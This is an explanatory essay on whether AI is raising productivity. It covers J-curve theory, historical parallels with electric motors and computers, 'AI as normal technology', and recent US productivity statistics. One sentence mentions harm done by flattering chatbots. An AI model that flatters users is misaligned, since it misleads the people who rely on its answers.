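Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this reasoning to computer hardware and software in the United States. They estimated that by the end of 2017 total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures showed.

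### Electric motors

The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Syverson cites it to illustrate how much the full benefit of a new technology depends on complementary intangible investment.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what the factories had to change. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in a whole room.

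American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts, partly because these were already installed and owners knew their faults. In 1895, a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, was driving 1,200 looms. Steam was also still cheaper than electricity for large plants in the early 1890s, which slowed the switch. Engineers then began to recommend small groups of machines, each with its own motor and a short shaft, and later each machine got its own motor.

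Steam engines provided about 80 per cent of the power for factory machinery around 1900. Electric motors had overtaken them by 1920 and provided about 78 per cent by 1929. Devine sets these dates beside figures for manufacturing productivity:

| Year | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 167 | 59 |
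| 1919 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year from then until the early 1950s. In the 1920s it grew by about 5.6 per cent a year. Output per unit of capital fell by half over forty years, then rose by half over the next ten years.

This is good evidence of a delay, but not of a J-curve in the strict sense, because the figures don't show how much uncounted investment the factories made. Electrification may not explain all of the gains of the 1920s. Devine says it let industry get more output from each unit of labour and capital, but also that it was accompanied by better factory organisation.

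A reader commenting on Syverson's article argues that David's case involved a threshold, with factories gaining nothing from individual motors until the old power system wore out and they could rebuild the whole plant, and then gaining a lot at once. Devine's account is more gradual, since a factory could drive its machines in groups before it gave each one a motor. If AI has a similar threshold, measured gains could stay near zero for years and then jump, so early figures would be an even poorer guide to later ones.

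### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared in the following decade. According to Syverson, American labour productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice its rate in the 2010s.

The length of the delay depends on the starting date. The computer boom began eight years after Solow's remark, but companies had been buying computers since the 1950s. The delay for AI is similarly hard to measure, because firms were using older forms of machine learning long before ChatGPT. The computer boom lasted only about nine years, so a long wait doesn't guarantee a long period of fast growth.

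Both precedents have another weakness, which is that people chose them knowing that they had succeeded. Fuel cells have also been around for a long time, and no boom has followed. In a technology's early decades, it can be hard to tell whether it will eventually transform the economy.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's economic gains are still to come, so their explanation of the delay does not depend on errors in the statistics. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also counts electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not belittle AI. They use it to mean that AI is a tool people will adopt as they adopted earlier tools, not an autonomous superintelligence.

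Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, illustrates this with law. Training the next language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers is diffusion. The reviewer reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that most advances in generative AI so far are inventions, and that diffusion is still distant.

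AI spreads most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in such fields the use of AI lags decades behind its abilities, because institutions, organisations and regulators can change only so fast. Even if a model passes medical examinations, a hospital that wants it to set drug doses also needs evidence from its own wards, a regulator's approval, and nurses who know when to overrule it. In slides based on their essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

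A plateau in capability would also slow economic gains, and the remedy would be better research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption would hold even if next year's models were twice as good, because nurses would still need retraining. If slow adoption is the cause, the remedy is to make adoption easier, and Narayanan's slides advise policymakers to promote diffusion.

The rising test scores of 2026 are evidence against a plateau. They are compatible with slow diffusion but don't confirm it, because Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about organisations. Baily and colleagues offer more relevant evidence from case studies of information, healthcare, finance and electricity. Programmers adopted generative AI quickly. Companies in all four sectors were trying it out, but they often ran into regulation, a shortage of skills or high costs, and some of their efforts have disappointed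 so far.

In their companion guide of September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can get access to a chatbot instantly but need time to fit it into their work. They acknowledge that some effects arrived fast. AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while many people had predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say had not happened. Individuals can start using a chatbot without anyone's permission, so the limits on organisations don't protect them from its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's view faces a harder test in software engineering, where firms have adopted AI quickly.

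One of their predictions is easier to check. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over, and whether the prediction held will depend on how much setup and supervision "out of the box" allows.

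### Whether the J-curve can excuse any result

The understatement can last well beyond a decade, so Syverson argues that even persistently slow growth, despite wide use of AI, would not show that AI has no effect. Sceptics find this too convenient, because if slow and fast growth both fit the theory, growth figures can't test it. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, accept that flat national figures could mean either that AI's gains are modest even after it has spread or that firms are still adjusting to it.

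Uncounted investment can explain weak measured growth for only a limited time. Suppose that true output grows by 2.5 per cent a year, that the statistics show 1.5 per cent, and that uncounted investment starts at 5 per cent of true output. To keep hiding a full percentage point of growth, uncounted investment has to rise to about 14 per cent of true output after ten years and 22 per cent after twenty. If training, redesign and similar work that the accounts miss made up that much of the economy, surveys of what people do at work would surely show it. A smaller gap between true and measured growth could last longer, but it would explain less of the weakness.

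Economists can also use share prices to estimate the uncounted investment directly. If a dollar of software in a company's books adds more than a dollar to the company's market value, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson attribute the excess to assets that the books leave out. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this method to 2006–2020 data on listed firms in five countries in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*.

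Research on the productivity J-curve found that official figures understated American total factor productivity growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, mostly because of software. The understatement was much smaller in Britain, France and Germany, and close to zero in Japan. The J-curve may therefore explain part of the weakness in American productivity growth, but it explains little of the weakness in Europe and Japan in the 2010s. The American figures were still on the downward part of the curve in 2019, so the later rise that the theory predicts had not yet appeared.

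The method assumes that investors value companies correctly. If they are overpaying for AI companies, it will count the excess as hidden assets, and the results for the years since 2022 could be badly wrong. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys avoid this problem in *Unveiling the J-curve* by using records of transactions between Belgian businesses to measure what each firm invested in software, research, design, training and organisation. They also found a J-curve, this time within individual firms.

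A stricter test would compare firms by when they reorganised. If the J-curve applies to AI, firms that rebuilt their work around it in 2024 should at first look less productive than similar firms and later pull ahead. Firms that reorganised in 2026 should follow the same path two years later. Firms that bought the same tools but did not reorganise should show neither the dip nor the rise. A later rise without the initial dip would be weak evidence, because well-managed firms probably reorganise earlier and would have grown faster anyway.

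Syverson found that productivity growth has picked up more in sectors that use AI more, but the link is weak enough that it could be chance. Such data also can't distinguish a sector in the middle of an expensive reorganisation from one that AI has not helped.

### Reasons for a shorter or longer delay

AI is in some ways easier to adopt than electricity was. Factory owners had to buy motors and eventually rearrange their plants, while office workers can use a language model on a computer they already have. Fruits and Stout report that people adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. AI can also do some of the reorganising, since a coding agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records.

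New firms can design their work around AI from the first day because they have no existing work to reorganise, just as the owner of a new factory could design it around electric motors. Fruits and Stout summarise a study of business registrations which found that, after ChatGPT's release, more first-time founders started companies and new companies had smaller founding teams. Similarly, at the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output, AI helped a lot with new projects but much less with old ones.

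Errors are the main reason to expect a longer delay. A motor stops when it fails, but a language model usually gives a fluent wrong answer, so somebody has to check its work. Firms can learn to check selectively. In a study of accountants that Fruits and Stout describe, experienced staff used the AI's confidence scores to decide which entries to review, and companies using AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. In an accompanying experiment, however, accountants still sometimes accepted wrong suggestions. As part of the reorganisation, each firm has to work out which answers need checking in its own work.

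Rapid improvement can slow adoption too. A firm that redesigns its procedures around this year's model may have to redesign them again for the next one, which gives it a reason to wait. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) note that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies, and firms whose old methods still work can put off the change for decades. According to Devine, some American plants were still using electric motors to turn the old ceiling shafts in the 1960s.

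## What productivity statistics show so far

American productivity growth has picked up since the pandemic, and economists disagree about how much of the pickup comes from AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its latest figures on 5 November 2026. They cover the nonfarm business sector, which is most of the economy apart from farms and government. Output per hour there grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to the news agency ANI (2026). Output rose by 3.7 per cent and hours worked by only 0.1 per cent. Over the whole year, the gain was 2.1 per cent, as BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) records. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish report on the same release, gives revised figures for 2024 and 2025:

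| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Faster growth since late 2019 has left output per hour nearly 5 per cent higher than it would have been at the old rate. But growth was fastest in 2024 and then slowed, while firms used more AI every month. Many things besides AI affect growth in any one year, so the slowdown is only weak evidence against a large effect from AI.

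### Noise and revisions

An annualized quarterly growth rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. A rate of 3.6 per cent means output per hour rose by about 0.9 per cent in the quarter. If statisticians miss a quarter of 1 per cent of output, the headline figure is wrong by one percentage point.

Errors of that size are common. In March, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 per cent. A later release, reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, cut this to 1.8 per cent because estimated output growth had fallen from 2.6 to 1.5 per cent. For the second quarter of 2026, the BLS reported 1.4 per cent in August and 2.1 per cent in November.

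On 25 November the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). The BLS will probably have to raise its latest estimate of productivity growth, 3.6 per cent, by about one percentage point, unless the estimate of hours worked rises too.

Productivity growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), a data series from one of the regional banks of the US central bank, gives 4.6, 2.3, 0.1 and 1.2 per cent for the four quarters to mid-2026. These figures typically differ from their average by about 2 points. If that is normal, the uncertainty in an average of 16 quarters is

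2 ÷ √16 = 0.5 points

so it takes about four years of data to distinguish a trend of 2.5 per cent from one of 1.5 per cent with reasonable confidence. The wait may be somewhat shorter, because an unusually good quarter is often followed by a poor one, but no single release can settle the matter.

### Growth accounting

To find out where a rise in productivity came from, economists divide it into parts:

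growth in output per hour = capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + labour's share × growth in workers' skills + growth in total factor productivity

Economists call a rise in capital per hour worked capital deepening. Statisticians measure skills by pay, so an hour of a senior engineer's work counts for more than an hour of a trainee's. They calculate total factor productivity growth as the growth in output per hour that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital deepening and skills, so it includes any errors in those two estimates.

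Suppose output per hour grows by 2.5 per cent, capital per hour by 3 per cent and skills by 0.5 per cent, and capital receives 40 per cent of income. Then

total factor productivity growth = 2.5% − 0.4 × 3% − 0.6 × 0.5% = 1.0%

Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, applied this method to American businesses for the San Francisco Fed:

| Period | Output per hour, per year | Total factor productivity, per year |
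|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Growth in output per hour has risen by one point since 2023, but growth in total factor productivity has risen by only 0.2 points. Most of the difference comes from investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment, which together have added 1.3 points a year since 2023, nearly double their earlier contribution. During the computer boom, total factor productivity provided well over half of the growth.

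### Building data centres and using AI

Building data centres adds to GDP, but it also takes hours of work, so it raises output per hour only if the people doing it produce more per hour than the average worker.

Much of the equipment also comes from abroad. Kommersant's *Интеллект мешает росту* (2026) reports an estimate that imports of AI hardware subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from American GDP growth in the third quarter. The investment recorded for the same hardware offsets this subtraction. When a company imports a $1 million server, GDP rises by $1 million of investment and falls by $1 million of imports, so the purchase has no direct effect. Data-centre spending therefore adds much less to American output than its size suggests.

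Once a data centre is running, it counts as capital. If the building boom raises the growth of capital per hour from 2 to 4 per cent a year, and capital's share of income is 40 per cent, output per hour grows faster by

0.4 × 2% = 0.8 points a year

under the formula, even if the average firm uses AI no better than before. Li's capital term covers all investment, from lorries to laboratories, so only part of it has anything to do with AI.

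Using AI raises total factor productivity to the extent that AI is worth more than it costs. Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 for an AI service that does work which used to cost $1,500. The $1,000 pays for the AI company's computers and staff, which growth accounting already includes among the inputs. The other $500 is a saving that no input explains, so it raises total factor productivity. Hulten's formula adds up such savings.

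In practice the separation is less exact. Growth accounting assumes that new capital earns a normal return as soon as it is in place. A data centre that stands half empty, or whose owner sells its services below cost, produces less than this assumption implies, and the shortfall appears as lower total factor productivity. A building boom could therefore hide some of the gain from using AI, and the uncounted reorganisation behind the J-curve could hide more.

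### Adjusting for effort

A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals per hour with the same cooks and kitchen. Its technology has not improved, but a simple calculation of total factor productivity would show a gain. The San Francisco Fed therefore estimates changes in utilisation, meaning how hard people work and how many hours a week machines run, and subtracts the effect from productivity growth. Its method comes from the economists Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball, who infer effort mainly from changes in hours per worker, because when demand is high, employers ask for longer hours and people also tend to work harder during them.

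| Quarter | Total factor productivity | Utilisation | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.2% | 2.3% | −2.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −0.3% | 1.9% | −2.2% |
| Average | 1.1% | 1.5% | −0.4% |

The decline in the last line more likely reflects errors in measuring output and effort than a real loss of efficiency among American businesses during a year of rapid progress in AI. The San Francisco Fed calculated these figures in August, before the BLS raised its estimate for the second quarter, but that revision would add less than 0.2 points to the average. The adjusted series does not support the claim that AI has transformed productivity, though it is too noisy to rule out an AI contribution of a few tenths of a point a year.

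### The case that AI already shows

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Brynjolfsson's argument, made in the *Financial Times* in February 2026, that productivity gains from AI had become visible. The government had just cut its estimate of US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasts put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 per cent. Strong output growth with few new workers implies rising productivity, and Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He concluded that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve, though he wanted several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend.

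Later data weakened his case. The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.3 per cent, and the revised release showed business output growing at only 1.5 per cent in the last quarter. Productivity growth of 2.3 per cent is still well above the previous decade's average, but that alone does not show that AI is the cause. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, said in the same month that AI was everywhere except in the incoming economic data.

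The causes of productivity growth are easier to trace in figures for single industries than in figures for the whole economy. In the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, output per worker rose by 13.7 per cent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). It rose by 2.2 per cent in the whole economy. Growth in the information sector has averaged 7.7 per cent a year since 2010, so the latest rise was about 6 percentage points above that average.

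The sector employs 1.8 per cent of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for about 7 per cent of output. The extra 6 points would add roughly

0.07 × 6 ≈ 0.4 points

to national growth. If AI caused all of that, it would explain nearly half of the amount by which national growth in output per worker exceeded its own average since 2010.

However, this sector includes data centres, which need a lot of equipment but few staff. Some of the rise is probably capital deepening within the AI industry, and is weak evidence that AI's customers have become more productive. Technology companies have also been cutting staff. newmoney's *Οι Αμερικανοί εργαζόμενοι είναι πιο παραγωγικοί από ποτέ*, a Greek report on a *New York Times* article, mentions 18 consecutive months of falling employment in the industry. If those companies overhired during the pandemic,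 laying off the excess staff would raise output per worker even without AI.

Economists working with the St. Louis Fed have also looked beyond the technology industry and found that productivity has grown faster in industries where workers report that AI saves them more time. This suggests that AI may be raising productivity, but industries where people adopted AI early may have been improving for other reasons.

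Limited use also keeps the national effect small, as it does in firms. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot* cites St. Louis Fed estimates that American workers use generative AI in slightly under 6 per cent of their working hours. If those hours are 15 per cent more productive, as in the study of customer-support staff, total output is higher by

6% × 15% = 0.9%

or about 0.3 points a year over three years. Realtid reports an estimate of AI's contribution so far of 0.25 to 0.5 points, which is consistent with this. A contribution of that size would be real and valuable, but smaller than the normal difference between one quarter and the next.

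*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and colleagues, 2025) starts with software instead of workers' time and finds a much larger effect, which comes from two sources. First, when software makers become more efficient, national productivity rises in proportion to the size of their industry. For example, if software-making is 6 per cent of the business economy and becomes 5 per cent more efficient each year, it adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth before anyone uses the better software. Second, when other firms invest in more software, their workers have more capital to use.

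American labour productivity grew by 0.8 per cent a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2.0 per cent a year from 2017 to 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of this acceleration to software, including research on software. They argue that AI can affect productivity statistics sooner than earlier technologies did because it improves an industry that is already large. Software accounts for about 4 per cent of GDP in some economies. Steam engine manufacturing did not reach that share until the 1860s, about a century after people began using steam engines.

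The calculation shows that software matters a great deal, but it does not separate AI from other software. The total also includes the online storage, video-meeting programs and ordinary business software that firms were buying. Bontadini and colleagues choose 2017 because Google researchers published the design behind today's language models that year, but most of the period came before ChatGPT, so much of the acceleration must have had other causes.

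### An acceleration that began too early

Timing is the main argument against crediting AI with the pickup. In his August article for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson dates the faster trend from mid-2022, after the distortions of the pandemic had passed. That was before ChatGPT's release, when spending on AI was still small compared with the economy. AI could have helped sustain the faster growth since then but is unlikely to have started it.

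Staff at the Federal Reserve's head office reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, published in November (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They judge that AI's effects on national productivity growth "appear to be small so far", and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think AI has all the characteristics of a general-purpose technology and will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity. They completed most of their analysis in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

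Carollo and colleagues also mention a possible measurement error. Software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Statisticians calculate real output by adjusting sales for price increases. If they count increases that reflect better software as inflation, they understate real output and productivity.

The rival explanation Syverson favors is a more dynamic economy. Americans started more businesses and changed jobs more often as the pandemic ended, just when the acceleration began. New firms can adopt better methods from the start, and job changers often find work that suits them better.

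newmoney adds low unemployment, digitisation and remote work. The unemployment rate has stayed at or below 4.5 per cent since October 2021, its longest run at such low levels since the 1960s. Employers who can't find staff have a strong reason to get more from the people they have. In March, Jerome Powell, who then led the Federal Reserve, said that he had never expected so many years of such high productivity, and that the effects of generative AI had not really begun to appear.

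Lower immigration could raise output per hour in another way, by changing who is working. Suppose 90 people in a town each produce $100 an hour and 10 people each produce $40. The average is $94. If five of the lower-paid workers leave, the average becomes

(90 × $100 + 5 × $40) ÷ 95 ≈ $96.80

which is 3 per cent higher, although nobody has become more productive. Growth accounting should put this into the skills term and leave total factor productivity unchanged. Immigration fell sharply only after the acceleration had begun, so it might explain part of the growth in 2025 and 2026 but not the 3.2 per cent of 2024.

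The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, even though its effects are not clear in national data. In a Federal Reserve survey this spring, which newmoney also describes, many firms said that more efficient AI-based processes had let them delay or avoid hiring. That fits the low growth in hours, but executives have an incentive to describe a hiring freeze as a success with new technology.

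### Comparing sectors, with and without retail

If AI caused the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson tested this by calculating each sector's contribution to national growth, defined as its productivity growth times its share of all hours worked. A sector with 10 per cent of hours and productivity growth of 2 per cent contributes 0.2 percentage points. He compared the change in each sector's contribution from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the share of its firms using AI in 2025, giving large firms more weight.

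The link between AI use and productivity acceleration was positive but could be due to chance, largely because retail accelerated sharply while using little AI. Without retail, the correlation was more than twice as strong and considerably less likely to be due to chance, but Syverson warns that ignoring the sector means "treading on thin statistical ice".

The warning is well founded, because with so few sectors, removing the one that fits worst will nearly always strengthen a pattern. Retail's rise also shows that a large sector can speed up considerably without heavy use of AI. The growth of online shopping may be one reason. Whatever the cause, it could also have contributed to the pickup in other sectors, including those that use a lot of AI.

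Li made a similar comparison and got a less favourable result for AI. She compared each industry's contribution in 2024 and 2025 with its contribution from 2006 to 2019. The contribution of professional services, one of the heaviest users of AI, grew more than any other industry's. Information, finance and education also use AI heavily, but their contributions did not grow. Li's recent period matches the spread of AI better than Syverson's, which begins three years before ChatGPT's release. However, two years of data for one industry can easily mislead.

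Li's result for the information sector does not necessarily conflict with the 13.7 per cent that the St. Louis Fed reported. Li compares the sector's productivity growth with its pre-pandemic rate, which was already high, so fast growth alone does not count as an increase. The St. Louis Fed's figure also includes the first half of 2026, which Li's comparison leaves out. If the sector is now growing much faster than usual, the change is very recent.

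### Europe

European workers can use nearly the same language models as Americans, so if AI use were the main cause of the pickup in American productivity growth, productivity should also accelerate in the European countries where firms use AI widely.

The European data in Bontadini and colleagues' study cover 2010 to 2019, when software contributed less to growth in Europe than in the United States. Europe makes less software, but it lagged more in the growth of measured efficiency and of firms' software capital. They did not yet have enough post-pandemic European data to judge recent performance. Their figures therefore show that Europe entered the generative AI period at a disadvantage, which makes later comparisons harder. If Europe falls further behind, the cause could be slow adoption of AI or the same weaknesses as before. A European acceleration would be more informative, because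 the post-pandemic business boom in the United States could not easily explain it.

### What to look for in later figures

Several patterns would help to separate the use of AI from other causes:

| Figure | If using AI raises productivity | If other causes explain the pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity, adjusted for effort | Grows well above 0.7% a year for several years | Stays near its rate since 2005 |
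| Output per hour once data-centre building slows | Keeps growing by more than 2% a year | Returns towards 1.5% a year |
| Finance, education and professional services | Contribute clearly more than before the pandemic | Change no more than sectors that use little AI |
| Europe | Speeds up most where firms use AI most | Shows no link with the use of AI |

The slowdown in building would be an especially useful test. While companies are adding computers rapidly, capital deepening raises output per hour, which makes the gains from using AI hard to distinguish. When building slows, capital deepening contributes less, so continued fast growth in output per hour would have to come from somewhere else. Total factor productivity would then show whether firms were getting more from what they already had.

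Weak productivity figures over the next year or two would be hard to interpret. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes productivity alternates between long periods of fast and slow growth, and estimates which kind the economy is in. With data to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57 per cent chance of a fast period based on labour productivity, but only 21 per cent based on total factor productivity adjusted for effort.

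The two measures also diverged during the computer boom, when labour productivity accelerated more than total factor productivity from about mid-1996. The boom is obvious in today's data. However, when the San Francisco Fed gave its model only the data up to 1997, the probabilities of a boom were rising but still far from certain. Economists at the time faced even more uncertainty because they had only the unrevised figures.

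The resemblance gives some reason for optimism, but any investment boom, including one that later disappoints, tends to raise labour productivity before total factor productivity. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in February that most studies of the whole economy "find limited evidence of a significant AI effect", as quoted in CNA's *Fed must dig deep on AI impact to make right rate calls*. She thought it might be too soon for gains at individual companies to appear in national figures, or that the economy might not have reached that point.
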